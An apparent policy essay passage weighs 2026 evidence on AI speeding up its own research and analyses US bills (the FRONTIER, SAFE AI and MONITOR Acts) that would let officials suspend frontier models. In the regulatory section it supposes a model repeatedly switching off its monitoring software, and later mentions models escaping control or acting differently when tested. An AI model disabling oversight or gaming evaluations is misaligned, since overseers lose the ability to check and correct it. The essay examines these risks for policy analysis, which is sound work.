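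The forecast about science failed more than two years before its date. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Few readers in 2025 would have taken the forecast to allow for such a proof in 2026, though a defender could argue that mathematics is not an experimental science, or that people still choose the problems.

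All five signatories made this forecast, so its failure counts against both sides. It is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, since Kokotajlo's team agreed "only barely" with the joint outlook for 2029. The result is still compatible with the product view, because a computer can check a proof and AI has improved fastest at tasks with checkable answers. Kapoor and colleagues made this distinction central in November 2026, when they wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still conclude that institutions will limit the effects.

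The other team had moved in the opposite direction. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. Much of the evidence since then points to earlier dates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's recent progress several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

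### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work for this estimate. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the trend that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

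The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If the 26% that AI leads had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that the work would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or lower, because AI may have taken over tasks that weren't delaying other work.

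Anthropic has also measured judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, when someone had to decide what to try next. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is closer to the skill that proponents of the product view expect AI to lack, although choosing a next step in a project that a person designed is easier than designing the project.

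METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the speed-up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They scored Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmark results, and found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

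The estimate depends heavily on METR's method. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on about 2 and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

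Chan and Huamani (2026) add in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and found no bottleneck holding progress back. This counts against the product view, which relies on bottlenecks. But METR warned that the acceleration might not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, to "messy" ones.

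The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist later proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments begun that year. OpenAI's rate of progress on the same kind of index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, so the company may have gotten the same benefit late. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not, but Anthropic does not let METR publish most of it.

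Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind credited the unusually strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. However, in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains.

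Google's report warns against treating the amount of code that AI writes as a measure of research speed. In a METR note, however, Thomas Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that if Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as before, coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. The company as a whole could still speed up by less if its researchers have to wait for the same limited supply of chips.

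### What OpenAI's pretraining loss shows

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later stages of training, so lower is better. Developers seldom publish it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did so in November 2026, when he proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as a common measure for comparing companies.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's tests of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has left for each next piece of text. If the figures use natural logarithms, perplexity was falling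 by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14% a year.

The faster rate covers less than ten months, and people disagree about its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the most natural explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and then released a model in about March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas if AI is driving the research, the loss should keep falling at least as fast.

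Two broader capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis to explain this, that models differ in how much they gain from producing a longer output. Kaplan of Anthropic points out a more basic limitation, that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make its AI much better at research without changing its loss.

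### The CRUX test of open-ended research

Almost all of these figures come from work with a measurable target. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested work without such a target as part of CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long and messy tasks. They got the research questions of two unpublished papers from the researchers who wrote them. One question was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was how to detect when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

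An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with a $3,000 model budget, additional computing credits and full web access. The papers' authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. The NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

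The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing machines, but they gave up ambitious ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One agent planned at least 36 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents needed a new approach, but they responded mainly by adding caveats to their claims.

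Twelve collaborators predicted the results before the test. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Of the eleven who answered a question about engineering, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The experts underestimated AI at the part of research that a computer can check, much as the joint forecasters had in mathematics.

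Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the project, are also the best-known advocates of the product view. They published the reviews, and repeating one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. But both companies have since released stronger models, so the result applies to the agents of mid-2026.

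*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports slightly better results from October. Two AI models reviewed five papers that agents had written on questions they had chosen themselves. One reviewer considered all five good enough for a workshop, which has a lower standard than a main conference. The other was sure of this in only three of its ten reviews. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty. AI reviewers may share the agents' blind spots, so their reviews are weaker evidence than the rejections by human experts.

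The CRUX result and METR's estimate for Anthropic are compatible, because an agent with poor research judgement can still speed up a laboratory if people choose the questions and much of the remaining work has a measurable target. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development has such targets. The answer matters more than either result alone, because if work with measurable targets is enough, AI could accelerate its own development for a long time without ever passing a CRUX test.

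### Adoption and work in 2026

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the product view's comparison with electricity might suggest. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue as high as $65 billion by July, with about 6,000 customers each spending at least $100,000 a year. Investors are betting on further growth, and corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

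Revenue measures how much customers pay, not how much they have changed the way they work. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) offers rare evidence on the latter. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analyses on their own. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people try a tool quickly but reorganise their work around it slowly. But the survey covered a single profession early in the year, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

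By May 2026, the American economy as a whole showed little sign of disruption. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Kokotajlo's team also expected people to keep most jobs until strong AGI arrives, so these figures are mainly evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by then.

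Evidence on how AI affects individual productivity has changed within a year. METR ran randomised trials in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. In early 2025, AI slowed them down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data that suggest a material speed-up, but it also describes problems with the trial method. Such a trial needs developers willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as the tools improve.

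### Who holds the figures

| Figure | Who holds the underlying data | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that Claude leads | Anthropic | The company's own estimate |
| Rate of progress at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's conclusions, without most of the key evidence |
| Google DeepMind's speed-up | Google | The company's summary |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | OpenAI | A curve based on code that only OpenAI has |
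| CRUX results | The research team | Expert reviews, and full logs for one of the two papers |
| Revenue and large customers | AI companies and their investors | Company statements, estimates and leaks |
| Employment and wages | Government statistical agencies | Regular public statistics |

The best public data are on employment and wages, which change last. AI companies hold nearly all the data that could give an early warning, and what they publish can leave a different impression from what they know. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that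 version.

METR could make this comparison only because Anthropic invited it to. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's reports, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic did so. This is a useful safeguard because it lets readers know that evidence is missing.

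Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. People with the agent view have reason to take this concern seriously, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same. A growth rate reveals much less than the methods behind it, so it is a better candidate for mandatory disclosure.

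The state transparency laws do not require such figures. Companies that volunteer them choose their own definitions, test material and starting dates, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic's doubling and Google's steady progress reflect a real difference. A disclosure rule could make the figures comparable by requiring every frontier developer to use the same measures and to include its internal models. Including internal models changes the result. Mowshowitz notes that estimates of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the latest internal models, and that public models alone could still be consistent with steady progress and one jump.

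Independent access also matters for one-off demonstrations. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from one prompt for $916. Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google had not released the code, the prompt or the logs. Outsiders could not tell how much help the agents had, or whether they had copied an existing system.

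### Whether evidence can settle the dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence can reconcile the two worldviews, but they have named a result that would count against their own. In a passage that the joint essay quotes, they write that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved".

They don't specify what would count as achieving it. AI that leads a quarter of a company's research and speeds up the research as a whole is already improving itself under a loose definition, but a strict one would require AI to do the research without people. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers told it about signs that this could change soon.

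A doubling of speed would not distinguish the two views well, because both allow for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doubling is twice as likely if the agent view is right. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave the agent view a 10% chance should move to 18%, and someone who gave it 60% should move to 75%. The gap between them would grow from 50 to 57 percentage points. Only a result that one view almost rules out could nearly end the disagreement. For example, if a result were a hundred times as likely under the agent view, the same two people should move to 92% and more than 99%.

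A commenter on the joint essay asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The table lists answers that follow from the teams' arguments, but the teams have not committed to them.

| Question | Result that should move people toward the agent view | Result that should move people toward the product view |
|---|---|---|
| Does research keep accelerating? | Progress at several companies reaches four or more times the old rate, while computing power and staff grow as before | AI leads most research at a company, but progress stays near twice the old rate |
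| Can AI choose what to investigate? | Experts accept agents' papers on a dozen or more new questions | Experts keep rejecting them through several generations of models |
| Was OpenAI's break in pretraining loss a catch-up? | The loss keeps falling at the new rate, or faster, for years | The loss returns to its old rate of decline |
| Do test scores carry over to real work? | Software maintainers accept nearly every fix that passes the tests | Benchmarks saturate, but maintainers still refuse about half of the fixes |
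| Do firms still have to reorganise around AI? | Firms hand whole jobs to AI within months, without redesigning the work | Use keeps spreading task by task, and employment in exposed jobs holds up |

The results in the middle column could arrive quickly, and most would appear inside a few companies first. The product view mainly predicts that certain things will not happen, so its supporters must wait longer for confirmation, up to 50 years for the forecast about jobs. Lifland's median date for strong AGI was 2035, so a year or two without a sudden acceleration would not refute his view. Such an acceleration could refute Narayanan and Kapoor within months, but by then governments might have little time left to act on the evidence.

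## How reporting laws gain powers to correct or stop AI models

An early warning is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. Most of the American transparency, incident-reporting and whistleblower laws passed so far let officials learn about a dangerous model but give them little power to stop it. Congress began to consider stronger powers in the summer of 2026, and every major federal proposal since July would let the government block a model in some circumstances.

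### Two routes from the same information

Suppose a developer tells the government in a confidential summary that one of its unreleased models has repeatedly switched off the software that monitors it.

On the product route, a regulator compares the company's conduct with a safety standard. An auditor finds out why the monitoring failed, and an official orders the company to repair it. If the model harms someone, a court can make the company pay. The company normally keeps using the model during the repair, because everyone assumes its engineers can fix the fault and that fines and lawsuits are enough reason to do so.

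Under the autonomous-agent view, the government first decides in advance which behaviours or abilities are too dangerous. A developer must stop running any model that crosses this threshold, even internally, until it shows that it can control the model. The government then requires companies to get a licence before they train or release a powerful model. The last step is an international agreement with some means of verifying it, because a pause in one country achieves little if a rival elsewhere carries on.

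Both routes begin with the same report but differ mainly in whether the model runs while the evidence is unclear. The product route keeps it running until someone finds a fault, whereas the agent route requires someone to show that it is safe before it can be turned back on.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The federal bills of 2026 combine the two routes. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), covered developers based only on their revenue. Their July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also counts spending and places developers in three tiers.

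| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Reports on new models and on critical safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A public safety framework, a yearly audit, summaries of risk from internal use, and registration |
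| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The top tier probably contains about five companies. A laboratory that spends $2 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. If it never releases its model, it only has to report incidents.

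A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them, so efficiency gains would let increasingly capable models fall outside the law.

### From audits to corrections

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. If a company's framework promises to test for biological weapons risks every six months, a large developer's yearly auditor checks whether the company ran the tests, while a very large developer's licensed verifier judges whether testing every six months is enough.

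The verifier sends a report with recommended corrections to the company and the Under Secretary simultaneously, at least twice a year. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

A company that hides records from the verifier or misses a deadline faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary can apply pressure indirectly in two ways. The first is to write the advice into the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, after which a court could order the company to comply. The second is to set a rule on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The bill requires this rule but hardly describes it. Product regulators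 rely mostly on ordinary orders to fix a fault, and the sponsors left this part of the bill the least developed.

The verifier must judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $30 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the verifier thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Forecasters disagree about AI risk by more than a factor of ten, so two competent verifiers could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. People can agree on transparency without agreeing on these probabilities, but a verifier applying this standard must use professional judgement to estimate them.

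The company also chooses its verifier, and could choose one that gives low estimates. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, which discourages leniency. Few firms would take the work without some protection from lawsuits, but the bill shields verifiers from all suits over a catastrophe except those for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The threat of losing a licence therefore has to provide most of the deterrence that liability provides in other professions.

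*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would reduce the conflict of interest by having government examiners do the main checks. The government would also assign some of the private audits, much as in the Gujarat experiment. Developers would have to file quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, which the state laws do not require.

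### The emergency power

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It applies to all three tiers. The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
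2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. After a written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order for up to 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals.

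A provisional order issued on 1 March could therefore run until 15 April, and a final order until 14 July. Until the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. At the pace METR has measured, a company that lost these 135 days to a mistaken order could fall behind its rivals by one doubling in the length of tasks its models can complete. The Secretary must cancel an order once the danger has passed.

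Anyone who violates an order can face a penalty of $10 million a day. Over 135 days that comes to $1.35 billion, or about 3% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $40 billion. Executives may worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. An order covers modified copies of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, new models trained largely on its outputs.

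A Secretary could use the power often or almost never, depending on how "imminent" is read. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, a risk that exists now qualifies even if the disaster is years away. A Secretary with the agent view could suspend a model now because it might escape control in 2029. A company would argue that "imminent" must have its usual meaning, and a Secretary with the product view would probably agree.

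The section would also bar every federal official except the Secretary, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The limit would reassure people who worry about the government's use of other powers against Anthropic, but if the Secretary refused to act, nobody else in the executive branch could act on these grounds.

The Secretary would need good information to make a good decision. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but only top-tier developers have verifiers. Other developers' incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and the bill funds the office only through registration fees. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism.

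### Product recalls and unreleased models

The table sorts the main provisions of the July bill by the route they fit best.

| Provision | Route | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports and published frameworks | Both | They supply information and leave decisions to others |
| Minimum requirements for frameworks | Product | They work like a safety standard |
| Yearly audit, fines and court orders | Product | They make a company keep its promises |
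| Assessment by a licensed verifier | Product, with a link to the agent route | The verifier recommends repairs but must refer imminent dangers to the Secretary |
| Registration before development | Product for now | Officials collect a form and a fee, with no stated power to refuse |
| Suspending a released model | Both | It protects users, as a recall does |
| Suspending development or internal use | Agent | It stops a model that no customer can buy |
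| Extending an order to derived models | Mostly agent | A dangerous ability or tendency may pass from one model to another |

Suspending a released model is much like a product recall. When American regulators find a safety defect in a car, they can order the manufacturer to fix it, which doesn't require anyone to believe that the car has goals. A company that runs a model on its own servers can recall it more easily than a carmaker can recall a car.

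The comparison is weaker for an unreleased model. A carmaker is free to crash prototypes on its own test track. On a pure product view, an unreleased model has no users to protect, and its failure mostly harms the company.

However, governments also regulate dangerous workplaces. An inspector can stop work in a chemical plant before the plant has sold anything, because a leak could poison the neighbours. Someone with the product view could accept suspending an internal model for the same reason, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that an internal model can harm outsiders. That argument supports better containment and a suspension until the repair is complete. If a model is working as intended, the argument doesn't easily support stopping it on the grounds that its successors might become uncontrollable, which is the case people with the agent view care about most.

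The July bill falls well short of the full agent route because it doesn't require licences for models or address international verification. But its registration rule is closer to a licence than it looks, since a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. If Congress later gave officials even one ground for rejecting a statement, the register would become a licensing system.

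### Pre-emption as the price of agreement

AI companies would rather follow one national law than fifty state laws. Many safety advocates also want a federal law, because few states can test models or protect confidential information about them. Pre-emption lets the two groups make a deal in which companies accept federal duties and states lose the right to impose their own.

There is a reasonable case for the trade. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for everyone. In a 2025 draft statute, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a national law for developers that would leave states in control of how people use AI. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would burden start-ups and open-source projects most.

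The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the floor set by the states "into a federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax. The July bill would override less state law, but with no expiry date. It would pre-empt state rules on the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate the use of AI and set rules for their own purchases.

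If Congress had passed the July bill, California would at first have gained more than it lost. The bill requires audits and federal minimum standards, which SB 53 does not, and state attorneys general could enforce it. The main initial loss would have been for whistleblowers. The larger loss would have come later, because California could not have strengthened its rules in these areas if the federal ones proved too weak.

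Another problem is that the ban covers state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court would have to decide what "new" means. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, describes the bill as overriding new state laws. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

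The ban may also cover more models than the federal duties do. It stops states from requiring reports of safety incidents involving "an AI model", while the federal duty applies only to models above 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, nobody could require an incident report about a very capable model below that threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it. A judge might read the clause more narrowly because its heading mentions frontier AI.

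Finally, the federal duties could disappear while the ban remained. If a court struck down the disclosure rules under the First Amendment, nothing in the bill would automatically restore the states' powers. Adding a sentence to the bill that makes the ban depend on the duties would solve this.

In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked federal proposal from Anthropic was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. He feared that a weak law would use up Congress's willingness to act.

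### The proposals of autumn 2026

By September, Senate negotiators were working on their own version of the trade. Drawing on a Reuters report, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. A duty of care is a typical product-route measure. The government could also block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The draft would override state AI laws.

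Two House proposals published on 19 November dropped that part of the trade: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and an outline of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the SAFE AI Act would provide civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, also wanted states to be able to set their own safeguards.

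Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest toward the autonomous-agent view, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would have a system for evaluating models and the power to block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

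| Proposal | Power to correct or stop | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Mainly disclosure, audits and incident reports | Displaced for three years | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Licensed verifiers and emergency orders | Displaced in three areas, with no end date | Introduced and sent to two House committees |
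| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care and power to block releases | Displaced | In negotiation when reported, with no text published |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Evaluations and power to block models | Stronger laws survive | Revised version published |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | Outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority | Stronger laws survive | Text of discussion draft released on 2 December |
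| MONITOR Act (December) | Approval before release | Stronger laws survive | Introduced in the Senate |

None of these is law. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had hoped a committee would take up H.R. 9925 in September and add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). At the start of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral in July. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

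The November texts show that some legislators, though not necessarily Congress as a whole, no longer think they must give up state powers to get a federal law. A bill also needs the Senate's approval, and the Senate talks included Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz. Companies have less reason to support new federal rules if they get no relief from state ones.

Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, although the president disclaimed any licensing in the June order.

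### How early choices shape later ones

Path dependence means that early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote at the governor's request and published in June 2025, uses the internet as an example. The internet's early designers built it for a small community of researchers who mostly trusted one another. Adding security after billions of people had come to depend on it was much harder than it would have been at the start.

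A reporting law similarly shapes later laws by establishing which agency receives the reports, which companies are covered, and what information officials are used to seeing. Once an agency has a list of frontier developers, staff who understand them, and a secure way to receive their secrets, Congress needs only a few pages of legislation to give it the power to stop models. Without these things, that power would be nearly useless.

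The early choices can also favour the product route. If auditors spend ten years checking whether companies follow their own frameworks, they will become good at checking documents. Companies will have built departments to work with them, and both auditors and companies may resist a switch to testing the models themselves. The California report recommended that governments be able to revise their thresholds and replace the measure they use. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, and any other correction would need a new act of Congress.

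When a federal law leaves states free to set stricter rules, Congress can later take that freedom away. In 1933, Congress required companies to disclose facts about their shares but left in place stricter state laws that let officials forbid an offering they considered unfair. In 1996, it removed that state power for shares traded on the main national exchanges.

Political positions can also reverse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that in 2023 OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models, and that the federal government later opposed state attempts to regulate them. By December 2026 a senator had proposed licences again.

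### From labels to approval in American drug law

The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 was largely a disclosure law. If a medicine contained certain dangerous substances, such as alcohol, morphine or cocaine, its label had to state how much. The law also banned false labels and adulterated drugs, but companies did not have to test a medicine before selling it.

In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold it as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which made the label false. Reformers had been promoting a stronger bill since 1933, and in 1938 Congress passed a new law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If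 the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling it.

The final step came after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, chiefly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, and in 1962 Congress passed a version of his bill. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

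A current AI proposal resembles the 1938 drug law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Unlike the FDA, which had the power to object, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute notes that such a rule is only as strong as the agency's capacity to finish its tests on time.

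### Why the Toxics Release Inventory remained a disclosure law

In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress required factories to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the reports as the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory that reports accurately does not violate this law, no matter how much it releases.

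The first figures embarrassed many companies. By the end of the 1990s, reported releases of the original chemicals had fallen by nearly half. New ways of estimating releases, or other laws, may explain some of the fall, but investors, neighbours and journalists clearly used the data. Congress expanded the reporting in 1990 but never turned the inventory into a system of permits.

One reason is that the government already had other laws against pollution. The first reports showed that factories were releasing more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. This helped persuade Congress to add new controls in 1990, but it added them to the Clean Air Act instead of the reporting law.

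The harm was also harder to trace. Investigators could connect the deaths of 1937 to one product from one company, but a cancer in a town with several factories may have many causes and appear decades later. Legislators can therefore seldom point to a single decision that they wish an official had been able to stop. Drug regulators could also judge a drug before its sale by using animal tests and, later, controlled trials, while no single test can assess the yearly emissions of thousands of different factories.

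### How far the comparison holds for AI

Frontier AI resembles drugs more than factory emissions. A few companies make identifiable products, investigators can often trace a serious failure to a particular model, and no existing American regulator has clear authority over the danger. Congress also has several bills granting stronger powers that it could take up after a disaster, as it did in 1937 and 1962. If the comparison holds, a federal AI disclosure law is more likely to grow into a requirement for approval before release than to stay a disclosure law.

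The biggest weakness in the comparison with drugs is the lack of a reliable test for AI models. A model may behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug does not do. An official who had to approve models could measure many of their abilities but would know much less about how they would behave after approval. The official could then end up approving models as a formality or refusing nearly all of them.

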